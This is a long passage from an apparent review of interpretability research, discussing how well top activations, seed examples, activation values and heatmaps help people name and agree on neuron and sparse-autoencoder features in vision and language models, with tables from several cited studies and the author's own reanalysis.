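The experiments on InceptionV1 tested the network's own channels. If dictionary features have a single meaning more often than channels do, their top images should be easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and others tested this with several hundred people in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). In the title, "local" refers to single neurons and "distributed" refers to directions, such as dictionary features.

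The researchers would prefer one kind of feature to the other only if people found it easier to interpret and the model demonstrably used it in its decisions. The second condition guards against a dictionary full of features that are easy to interpret but have little to do with what the model does. People found the images that most strongly activated dictionary features easier to interpret than those that most strongly activated neurons.

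This fits the idea that top images are easier to understand when a feature has one meaning, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it. Dictionary features might also be easier because they respond to more familiar properties or their top images happen to look more alike. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing neurons and dictionary features that have equally varied top images.

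In a forced-choice task, a second meaning should barely lower people's accuracy if they see enough images. The viewer of the cat-and-car neuron scored 99.8% with nine images by looking for a match with any of them. The same strategy would still give 81% for a feature with ten equally common, unrelated meanings. If people do badly on a neuron even with nine strongly activating images, the neuron may therefore have many meanings, or none that people can recognise.

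With one image, the number of meanings matters much more. The same viewer would score 76% on the cat-and-car neuron and 55% on the feature with ten meanings, but close to 100% on a feature with a single, recognisable meaning. If this reasoning is right, the difference between one image and nine should be smaller for good dictionary features than the 18 points that Borowski and colleagues found, though these experiments didn't test this. Their 18 points also included the effect of weakly activating images.

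A naming task would show a second meaning that the forced-choice task can miss. Someone who sees six cats and three cars can match a new picture to either group, but in a naming task they would have to decide what to call the feature. Two people with perfect forced-choice scores could choose different labels.

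## Where top activations mislead and what adding the seed changes

People can agree on what the top ten activations share and still be wrong about the feature. The dataset may lack other inputs that activate the feature just as strongly, weaker activations may look nothing like the strongest ones, and the top inputs may share a property by accident. A seed input can cause new mistakes, but it can also expose some of these, because it needn't come from the same dataset or from the top of the ranking.

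### A different dataset, a different name

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meanings of neurons in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and took a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and ranked the sentences in each collection by their value at that position.

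For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels were about people taking out an object: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list alone suggests a clear and fairly specific answer about what the neuron responds to, but the three answers have nothing obvious in common.

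To find out how common this was, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of neurons), or sentences drawn at random.

| Set of ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
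| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators disagreed much less often about top activations than about random sentences. But the pattern usually changed with the collection, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four. The annotators were therefore agreeing about something that another collection would have replaced. (The table counts agreement on whether there was a pattern, not on what to call it.)

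The top sentences for random directions had a recognisable pattern as often as those for neurons did, even though a random direction has no special role in the model. A clear pattern among the top activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron or direction to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to the collections, each of which covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic or a form. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among the top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of similarities overlapped by 0.026 on average where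 annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). The difference fits the explanation, but both overlaps are small, so the result doesn't show that neighbourhoods account for most of the patterns.

The annotators probably contributed too. Two of the six found fewer than 0.6 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

Some patterns did hold across all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into five activation bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four for only 1.9%, which is still more than chance would produce.

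The study covered neurons and random directions in one model. Features from a sparse autoencoder may be less prone to the problem, but the Brazilian pictures and lamps of DINOv2 feature 9823 showed that they can still have it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) argues that research on explaining vision models has paid too little attention to the choice of dataset.

A seed from outside the dataset can reveal the problem. Someone who found neuron 221 through the question about Eric Clapton and then saw the top sentences from Wikipedia would notice that the song doesn't fit with the dates, which a second question from Quora would not have shown.

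### The middle of the range

A good label should describe more than the strongest activations. In earlier studies, crowd workers looked at a neuron's top images and rated how well a label described them. Workers can rate a label highly even if it fits none of the weaker activations, or if the neuron stays inactive on many other images that match the label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (later retitled *Beyond Top Activations*), tested labels on the whole range of activations instead. They scored each label by the correlation, across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, between the neuron's activation and whether the label applied. Having three workers check every picture would have cost about $600 per label, so they had to estimate the correlation from a sample.

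A random sample works badly because most labels apply to few pictures. Each ImageNet category has 50 pictures among the 50,000, and a random sample of 90 would contain none of them 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks the informative pictures more often and then corrects for having done so. They chose picture $x$ with probability

$$q(x) \propto \left|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x) + 0.001\right|,$$

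where $\bar a$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c$ is an estimate of whether the label applies, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate came from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In the final calculation, each picture's weight is inversely proportional to $q(x)$. The method was as accurate as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the pictures.

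A second problem was that the workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If only 50 of the 50,000 pictures belonged to a category, a worker with that error rate who checked them all would mark about 44 correctly and about 6,500 wrongly. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with a prior probability. When two workers both say that a label applies, a prior of 1% rises to only 31%, while a prior of 50% from SigLIP rises to 98%.

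With these methods, two workers could check each label against 90 pictures for 72 cents. The main study tested labels from five automatic methods on 200 neurons, half from ResNet-50 and half from a vision transformer. Linear Explanations, which picks the concept that best fits the full range of activations, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.16 and the other three about 0.12. Two of those three use a language model to write labels, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these labels were too specific because the methods focus on highly activating pictures.

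The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the methods differ in many other ways. SigLIP also guided the choice of the winning labels and helped combine the workers' answers. When the researchers combined the answers without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first for both models, but on ResNet-50 it led one of the two language-model methods by only 0.178 to 0.158, with standard errors of about 0.01. Even the best labels had a correlation of only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation, although the workers' mistakes will have lowered the figure.

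Neurons also respond to things their labels don't describe. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024), one neuron was labeled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road). It exceeded a set fraction of its maximum activation on about 19.7% of the images that didn't contain one.

The same problem arises in language models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found that top activations often suggested a single, clean pattern, whereas the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier. A discovery seed can come from anywhere in that 98%, so it may show the viewer something the top activations leave out, though one example can't show whether it is typical of the rest.

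### What top images share by accident

Pictures that strongly activate a feature usually have several things in common. If the top images for a feature that responds to glasses mostly show older men indoors, a viewer could name the feature "glasses", "older men" or "indoor scenes", and the pictures alone don't show which is right. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that assume any concept inferred from activating images is correct, and adds a step to catch the wrong ones.

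*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of images affects the label, using vision-language models in place of people. A model wrote a label based on images that activated a feature and images that didn't. GPT-4.1 then used the label to sort new images into active and inactive. The score, F1, combines the share of images GPT-4.1 called active that really were active with the share of all active images it found. Random sorting would score about 50%.

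The researchers tried the most extreme images and also random images from above different points in the range of activations. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the scores included these:

| Images shown as active | Synthetic faces | Cancer tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, above the 10th percentile | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Random, above the 50th percentile | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
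| Random, above the 90th percentile | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The most extreme | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

Strong activations helped on the synthetic faces, but on the tissue and satellite images, the most extreme images gave the worst labels in the table. Meissen and colleagues think that the top of the range in real data often contains outliers. They suggest, for example, that a feature for pale staining in tissue may respond most strongly to empty slides, which have very little staining but are poor examples of the concept. The strongest images may also be too alike to show what the wider set has in common.

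They tried to remove accidental properties by generating pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a face with and without glasses. Using these pairs instead of random inactive images raised GPT-4.1's score from 65.9% to 67.2% on faces, but lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5% on tissue and from 69.6% to 65.2% on satellite images. Removing glasses from a face is a well-defined change, but it's unclear what should replace the water in an image of open water.

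Real images that closely resembled the intended counterparts also did worse than random ones on all three datasets. This is surprising because near misses should be the most useful negatives. Meissen and colleagues' explanation is that real images differing only in the desired concept are rare. An image chosen for its overall similarity may differ in several small ways, and the labeller can't tell which one matters.

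A person might recognise an empty slide as an oddity and ignore it, so these scores don't measure how much worse human labels would be. But they show that an image can activate a feature strongly without illustrating it well. A seed could help if it shows the concept without the incidental details. A child outdoors wearing glasses would rule out both "older men" and "indoors", but another older man indoors wearing glasses would fit those wrong names as well as the right one.

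### Labels with gaps

A display of activating examples leaves out similar inputs that don't activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often similar texts fail to activate a feature. They collected 15 texts that activated each feature, ten from the top and five from the rest of the range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

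The study began with 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Removing features that were too rare or that failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples left 2,061, of which 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test. Most features did well on sensitivity, but 82 of the well-labelled ones (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which is inconsistent with these numbers. However, the 6% applies only to features that passed the filters, which may have favoured simple features.

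To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts were generated. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples of the same feature. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. This is good evidence that the gaps are mostly real, at least as far as a person can tell from the examples.

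One cause is feature absorption. Training penalises active features, so a general feature such as "math" may stay inactive on algebra texts if a separate "algebra" feature already covers them. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, which would make sense if larger dictionaries contain more of these specialised features.

*DECODE* (2026), a study of how people check automatically written labels, includes a similar case. One participant found that feature 13143 activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 activated only on "state". The first feature seemed to respond to every word with that prefix except "state". The participant noticed this only because the study displayed the two features side by side. A seed wouldn't have helped, because a word like "station" also fits the label "words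 that start with 'sta'".

### One seed and three kinds of top activations

No study appears to have directly compared showing people seed examples, top activations, or both, so the closest evidence is indirect. Stevens and colleagues' tool shows users a seed and top activations together, but their evidence is about the models rather than the users. The experiments with one image and with nine images used a top-activating image instead of a seed.

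The crowd task in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) would be fairly easy to adapt to a display that combines a seed with top activations. Annotators saw six images that strongly activated a feature, three from each of two classes. They answered whether the images shared a pattern, rated their confidence, described the pattern in a few words and marked whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Five people judged each set, and the researchers kept it if at least three had made a selection. If a seed replaced the images from one class, the task would measure agreement and confidence for the combined display.

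Until someone runs such a study, we can only predict what happens to agreement and confidence. Suppose the seed is a photograph of a zebra in long grass, and the feature's highest activation on any image is about 9. Most people who see only the seed will probably write "zebra".

If the top nine images also show zebras, the combined display confirms the name but adds little, especially if the seed's activation is 8.6. A seed at 5 is slightly more useful because it shows that a zebra can also produce a moderate activation, though not that most moderate activations come from zebras. A careful viewer would conclude that the feature responds most strongly to zebras, but would still want to see how it responds to a horse and a striped shirt. Agreement should be high with any of the displays and perhaps highest with the combined one. Confidence should also rise, probably more than is justified,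 since ten similar pictures provide little evidence about what else activates the feature.

The combined display is most useful when the seed shares only a broader property with the top images. Suppose the top nine images all show striped shirts and the seed, a zebra, has an activation of 6. People who see only the shirts will write "striped shirts", and people who see only the seed will write "zebra". Both groups will be wrong, even if the people within each group agree. A viewer who sees all ten images can reject "striped shirts", because a feature that responded only to shirts wouldn't reach 6 on a zebra. "Stripes" fits all ten, but so does "black and white" if the shirts have no other colours. Testing the feature on a chessboard or a red and yellow striped flag would help to separate the two.

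In this case, people may well agree less as their labels improve. Each display alone suggests a familiar noun, but the two together call for a more abstract label, and people may write "stripes", "black and white pattern" or "high contrast". They would probably also be less confident than if they had seen nine matching shirts. The drop might be small, because "stripes" is also a familiar category, and when students in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment saw three different dogs, they had little trouble extending the new word to dogs in general.

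The remaining possibility is a conflict. The top nine images show violins, which have no obvious connection to a zebra in long grass. If the zebra has an activation of 8.5, the feature is probably polysemantic, and the best label would be "violins, and something in the zebra picture". The second half has to stay vague because the viewer has only one example of it: the feature might respond to zebras, stripes or long grass. If the zebra has an activation of 0.9, "violins" is a better label, and the seed is probably an accident. (A defining seed can't be accidental in this way.)

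Without the seed's activation, a viewer can't tell whether the feature is polysemantic or the seed activates it only weakly. Some people will name only the violins, and some will list both objects. Others will look for something the pictures share, such as curved lines or the colour of dry grass and varnished wood. Agreement and confidence should both be lower than with either display alone. If people see the activation, they should agree more, especially when it's low. But they may still give more weight to the nine pictures than to the seed, even when the seed's activation is nearly as high. Michalski and colleagues' users mostly agreed on how to split a bird prototype, but they had ten patches to sort, so they didn't have to infer the second concept from a single picture.

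### When the seed gets in the way

People who see both seed examples and top activations may do worse than people who see only one of them. An ideal reasoner who knew how each example was chosen would do at least as well with both, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. People may find it harder to ignore a picture, particularly if it comes first or contains an obvious object.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) includes a picture that activates features for a football, a field and a crowd. Someone who saw only this picture as the seed for each feature would probably guess football all three times and be right at most once. Even the football feature matched imperfectly, since its examples included pictures unrelated to football. Seeing the seed alongside the top activations could still lead someone to label the crowd feature "football fans" or the field feature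 "football pitch". These labels are too narrow, and the person might not have thought of them without the seed.

There is slight evidence that people anchor on what they see first. Participants in *DECODE* could consult both activating examples and candidate labels from automatic methods. One read the candidates first and, according to the researchers, anchored on them. Another couldn't find a concept in the examples for feature 582 and borrowed the candidate "careful examination of records", but then went back to the examples, found several mismatches and marked the label for revision. These are observations of two people, and a written suggestion is much more explicit than a picture. Still, it seems sensible to show the top activations first and the seed second, so that the viewer already has an idea to test against the seed.

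More examples of the same kind usually help. When Meissen and colleagues raised the number of images from 1 to 24, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.2% to 60.9% on faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% on tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images. Most of the gain came from the first eight images. In the experiments on InceptionV1, people's accuracy also rose with the number of photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* mentions that pilot participants preferred nine reference images to four.

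More kinds of evidence don't always help. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test with partly covered photographs, people did no better when shown both photographs and synthetic images than when shown either alone. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, interpretability researchers labeled 27 features after testing their own prompts and artificially raising the features to see how the model's output changed. Delphi, a program that gives a language model a set of activating examples, produced the comparison labels. A language model then used each label to predict which texts activated the feature, and was right 58% of the time with the researchers' labels and 85% with Delphi's.

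Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the researchers' labels were more accurate but harder to apply. For one feature, a researcher's label listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Delphi's label was only "so far", and it scored 97.5%. The longer label may well describe real but rare activations that counted for little in the test. The researchers may also have paid too much attention to unusual cases they had found by experimenting. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but a viewer using a seed could also give too much weight to an unusual case, by stretching a good label to cover one weak activation.

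### Showing values and intermediate levels

An activation value tells the viewer how seriously to take the seed. Examples from the middle of the range show whether it has company. With both, the zebra seed leads to different conclusions in each case:

| Top images | Activation on the zebra | Images with an activation of about 5 | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 8.6 | Distant or partly hidden zebras | Zebras |
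| Striped shirts | 6 | Zebras, pedestrian crossings, window blinds | Stripes, especially on shirts |
| Violins | 8.5 | Violins and zebras, many partly hidden | Violins and zebras |
| Violins | 0.9 | Cellos and guitars | Violins and similar instruments |

The numbers and images are again invented, and real features will often be messier. If the images at 5 had nothing recognisable in common, a viewer should label only the strongest activations and say that the rest are unclear.

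Activation values also help when the top activations come from different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest activations between pairs of datasets, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. A viewer who saw the values would know which pattern was stronger, or that the two were about equally strong.

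*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) already illustrates features with images at several levels of activation. But values take effort to read, and Chiaburu and colleagues reduced their patch scores from a scale of 0 to 10 to three levels to avoid overloading participants. Someone studying a seed, nine top images and several lower bands, all with values, might pay less attention to each.

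A small sample can still cover the range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a simpler version of their method, which uses only the activations, also worked much better than random sampling. Each image's chance of being picked is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between its activation and the average. Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 on 100 images, 1 on 10,000 images and 0 on the remaining 39,900. About 49% of the sample would come from the strongest group, 39% from the weak group and 12% from the inactive images. The nine top images would all come from the strongest group, while nine random images would almost certainly include none from that group.

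Meissen and colleagues' results suggest that examples from a wider range would improve labels for real images, but their labellers were models, so the benefit for people is still a prediction. The most useful experiment would show separate groups the same seeds and top images, with or without activation values and intermediate examples, and ask everyone to predict activations on new images.

Examples with intermediate activations don't reveal the gaps that Tian and colleagues found, because an input in a gap has an activation of zero. A few random inactive inputs wouldn't reveal them either, because they would rarely resemble the concept. Someone looking at feature 13143 could study "sta" words at every nonzero level of activation and still expect the feature to respond to "state". To correct that expectation, the display would have to include "state" with its activation of zero.

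## Why agreement and confidence vary

A person who names a feature checks the name against the examples on the screen, not against the names others choose, so several people can be sure of their answers and still disagree. The study of six vision models by Colin and colleagues shows this best because participants both described features and rated their confidence. The researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people, after excluding people who did badly on practice or attention questions or whose completion time was far from the average.

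### Six models and one display

Participants saw a synthetic image, nine top images and their heatmaps, then either did the pointing task or wrote a description. A shorter paper on the same work, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports 228 people in the pointing task, which leaves 149 who wrote descriptions.

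The researchers had found the features through 559 discovery seeds, one ImageNet picture from each of 559 broad classes. Using the same seeds for every model gave them roughly comparable features, such as each model's most important feature for recognising a particular mud turtle.

The seeds weren't shown separately, so people who wrote descriptions would have seen a feature's seed only if it was among the nine top images. People in the pointing task may have seen the seed as the picture they had to click on, since there was one trial for each pair of picture and feature, but the paper describes that picture only as a "novel query image". The descriptions and confidence ratings are therefore evidence about top activations shown with a synthetic image, not about top activations shown with a seed.

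Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. For the description task, the researchers picked about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the hardest to locate to the easiest. The table gives average confidence and the median of the other scores.

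| Model | Confidence (1 to 5) | Agreement | Plausibility | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.68 | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B | 3.61 | 0.519 | 0.273 | 0.86 |
| CLIP | 3.51 | 0.440 | 0.266 | 0.80 |
| ViT-S | 3.43 | 0.493 | 0.274 | 0.80 |
| DINOv3 | 3.41 | 0.458 | 0.260 | 0.80 |
| SigLIP | 3.38 | 0.443 | 0.253 | 0.71 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed least about them. They were also worst at pointing to these features, and their descriptions of them had the second-lowest plausibility. People were about equally confident in their descriptions of ViT-B's features, but agreement was 0.519 for ViT-B and 0.433 for DINOv2.

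ViT-B's lead over each of the four foundation models was statistically significant, but DINOv2's last place is less certain, because CLIP and SigLIP were only 0.007 and 0.010 ahead of it. DINOv2's descriptions still had a plausibility of 0.259, which is well above the baseline of 0.19 and not far below ViT-B's 0.273.

Differences in confidence are harder to interpret. The models differ by at most 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and Colin and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. The pointing task had about 40 people per model. If the description task also gave each person features from only one model, about 25 people rated each model, and a few generous raters could have put DINOv2 ahead of ViT-B. It's safer to conclude only that people were at least as confident about DINOv2 as about ViT-B.

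Colin and colleagues also report correlations of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility and 0.30 between confidence and agreement. These are probably correlations across individual features or answers, since the six model averages in the table give only 0.22 and 0.06. With a correlation of 0.30, confidence accounts for about 9% of the variation in agreement.

The correlation may be weak partly because few people described each feature. The analysis includes 4,470 descriptions of roughly 1,800 features, or about 2.5 per feature, so each agreement score is based on very few comparisons. This makes the scores noisy, which would lower the correlation even if people's confidence were well founded. The averages for whole models are much less noisy because they combine hundreds of features.

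### Four combinations

Agreement and confidence can each be high or low, in any combination. Colin and colleagues published example features sorted by confidence and plausibility, but not by confidence and agreement. The last row of the table below uses the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. The other three examples are invented, and the answers in every row are guesses.

| Agreement | Confidence | Top images | What people might write |
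|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Waves, with the heatmaps on the water | "Water", "sea water", "waves" |
| High | Low | Fine ripples in sand, cloth and bark | "Wavy texture", "ripply lines" |
| Low | High | Dogs on lawns, with the heatmaps over both | "Dogs", "grass", "pets outdoors" |
| Low | Low | Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs | "Cats", "shiny things", "no idea" |

When people agree and are confident, the feature probably responds most strongly to something familiar that the display shows clearly. The name they give it can still be too narrow, as "Dalmatians" was.

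People who agree but aren't confident may have noticed the right property but doubt that a network would respond to it, or they may lack a good word for it. If they can reliably find the ripples in a new picture in the pointing task, they understand more of the feature than their confidence suggests.

Low agreement with high confidence suggests a problem with the display. If all nine pictures show dogs on lawns, everyone can find a name that fits them all, such as "dog" or "lawn", and nothing on the screen shows that other names fit equally well. More pictures of dogs on lawns would fit the same names, so it would help to show a dog indoors and an empty lawn instead, each with its activation.

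If agreement and confidence are both low, the feature may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something people can't see. Sorting the images into groups before asking people to name each group would help distinguish these cases. If people then agree on "cat faces" for one group and "car fronts" for another, the feature has several recognisable meanings. If they still can't name the groups, the images may share a property that people don't notice.

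### Focused features and familiar categories

Some features are active in one small part of a picture, while others are active across most of it. Colin and colleagues measured this property, which they call locality, with a formula applied to each heatmap. If $x$ is the list of values at the heatmap's $n$ pixels, then

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if a single pixel has all the activation and 0 if every pixel has the same amount. On a small heatmap of 49 cells, a feature that is equally active in 4 cells and inactive elsewhere scores 0.83. One that is equally active in 36 cells scores 0.17.

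Across the six models, locality correlated with agreement (0.82), plausibility (0.99) and pointing (0.91). Colin and colleagues suggest that a focused feature gives people something definite to look at, such as an object part or a texture, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the active regions share. In the invented example of dogs on lawns, most people would probably have written "ears" if the heatmap had highlighted only the dogs' ears.

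The score doesn't depend on whether the active pixels are adjacent, so four cells in the four corners would also score 0.83. The researchers therefore measured how well each heatmap compressed as an image file, since a few solid patches take less space than scattered dots. Models with more compressible heatmaps had higher agreement (a correlation of 0.88), but the corresponding results for plausibility and pointing weren't statistically significant.

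Locality may instead matter because focused features might respond to things that already have names, such as beaks and wheels. People might name these just as well without a heatmap. In the earlier experiment with partly covered photographs, blurring everything except the important patch didn't improve people's choices. Showing people the same features with and without heatmaps would help separate the two explanations.

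Colin and colleagues also compared the models with human judgments of similarity. In an odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two, and a model does the same task using its internal vectors. Some sets of three test broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, while others test fine ones, such as how similar two kinds of butterfly are.

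The models matched people on 83.5% to 87.8% of the fine distinctions, but these scores didn't predict how interpretable their features were. On the broad distinctions, they matched people on only 40.8% to 50.7%, where guessing would give 33%. Models that did better on the broad distinctions tended to have more interpretable features, with correlations of 0.84 for pointing and 0.85 for plausibility. A model that groups things into the same broad categories as people may learn features that fit people's words better.

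The evidence that alignment helps people agree is weaker than the paper's reported correlation of 0.85 suggests. The paper gives the same figure for alignment and plausibility. Recalculating with the alignment scores from the shorter paper reproduces the plausibility figure, but with the published agreement scores it gives only 0.58 for agreement, which isn't statistically significant with six models. The 0.85 for agreement may be a copying error, particularly since the paper's text claims significance only for pointing and plausibility. The same calculation gives 0.22 for alignment and confidence, so alignment does little to explain why people felt surer about some models than others.

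Each of these correlations uses only six points, one for each model. The paper calls them rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91. The nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94. They seem to be ordinary correlations, which a single extreme model can change a great deal. For broad alignment and pointing, the actual rank correlation is 0.77, which isn't statistically significant with only six models.

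Counting the appendices, the researchers report 33 correlations between eleven properties and the three measures of interpretability, so one or two could have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the 0.82 for agreement (p = 0.048) could be a chance result.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show which property matters, because locality and broad alignment may vary together, as Colin and colleagues point out. The two models with the highest agreement are also the two trained on labelled images, which could produce features that match everyday nouns. Training otherwise similar models to have more or less focused features would be a better test.

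### Viewers with different words

A score based on wording can't distinguish people who disagree about a feature from people who describe the same feature in different words. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, measured agreement by how people grouped pictures, which distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers started with an image classifier and 12 kinds of bird. For each kind, they trained a small extra network to reproduce the classifier's score from five features instead of 4,096. They then made heatmaps of the features that contributed most to each prediction, 73 to 170 per kind of bird. They mixed the heatmaps for the five features together and gave them to five annotators, who decided for themselves how to group them and named the groups.

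To compare two annotators, the researchers paired each group from one person with at most one group from the other, choosing the pairs that had the most heatmaps in common. They then calculated what share of the heatmaps that both people had named fell into paired groups. This share averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.69 for mallards and common terns to 0.96 for red-winged blackbirds.

Their example of two annotators shows how words and groups can differ:

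| First annotator | Second annotator | Heatmaps in common |
|---|---|---|
| "Wing" (34 heatmaps) | "Open Wing" (28) | 23 |
| "Eye" (13) | "Eye" (20) | 12 |
| "Beak" (12) | "Nose" (7) | 7 |

The first annotator labeled as "Beak" all seven heatmaps that the second annotator called "Nose". They evidently saw the same thing, but comparing their labels would have counted some disagreement. Both annotators also used the label "Eye", but not for all the same heatmaps. The second annotator's group was larger, and only 12 of its 20 heatmaps were also in the first annotator's group.

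"Wing" is a more general label than "Open Wing", so the two lead to different predictions. If a feature responds only to open wings, someone who calls it "Wing" will wrongly expect it to respond to a bird with folded wings. But as with "dog" and "Dalmatian", the annotator who wrote "Wing" may have noticed that the wings were open and not bothered to mention it.

Average agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when the researchers let one annotator's group match several of the other's. More than half of the mismatches disappeared once one annotator was allowed to divide a concept more finely than the other. Some of this rise is automatic, because looser matching can't lower the score. The paper doesn't report how much agreement random groups would produce, and two annotators who each have one large group could match fairly well by chance.

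The annotators could also leave heatmaps unnamed, and for most kinds of bird they left roughly 20% to 40% unnamed. They mostly agreed about which ones, since the most common outcomes were that all five annotators named a heatmap or none did. Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear part of the background. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group.

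This freedom makes the 0.78 higher than it would be if people had to name every heatmap, because heatmaps that neither person named don't count. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the heatmaps that at least one of them named. Multiplying the two averages suggests that only about 62% of the heatmaps that either person named were named by both and fell into matching groups.

The study is small, and the annotators all worked with pictures of birds, which have body parts that everyone can name. People would probably use a wider range of words for textures or scenes. Still, the study gives a good reason to have people sort new pictures as well as write names. Sorting would show whether people who write "beak" and people who write "nose" disagree about the feature or only about the word.

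### Word lists and pictures

Agreement may also depend on the kind of examples people see. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested concepts from a library of more than 33,000 they had built to train a language model. Annotators saw only a list of words for each concept, not the texts the words came from.

The researchers ranked the words by lift, which is how often a word occurs in texts about the concept divided by how often it occurs in all texts:

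$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

Suppose "ISBN" occurs in 2% of texts about academic publishers and 0.01% of all texts, while "book" occurs in 30% and 3%. Lift, the ratio of the two rates, is 200 for "ISBN" and 10 for "book". A list of words ranked by lift would put "ISBN" above "book", although "book" is far more typical of those texts. Like top activations, such lists show the most distinctive examples and leave out much of what is ordinary.

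Nine annotators wrote 303 names for 100 concepts. They also rated from 1 to 5 whether the words in each list formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Annotators gave a 4 or 5 to 55% of the lists they rated, a 3 to 27%, and a 1 or 2 to 17%.

People often disagreed about whether there was a concept at all. For 53% of the concepts, everyone agreed on whether the list was coherent. Three people judging independently, each with a 55% chance of calling a list coherent, would have been unanimous about 26% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, so differences between the concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from chance.

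In a second stage, eight annotators rated how well different names fit the same lists. They did not rate names they had written or know where the names had come from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

The names people wrote were much better than names taken from other concepts, but 37% of the ratings they received were below 4. So people were often unconvinced by a name that someone else had thought suitable for the same words. The language model's names may have done better partly because the model had more than the word list to work from.

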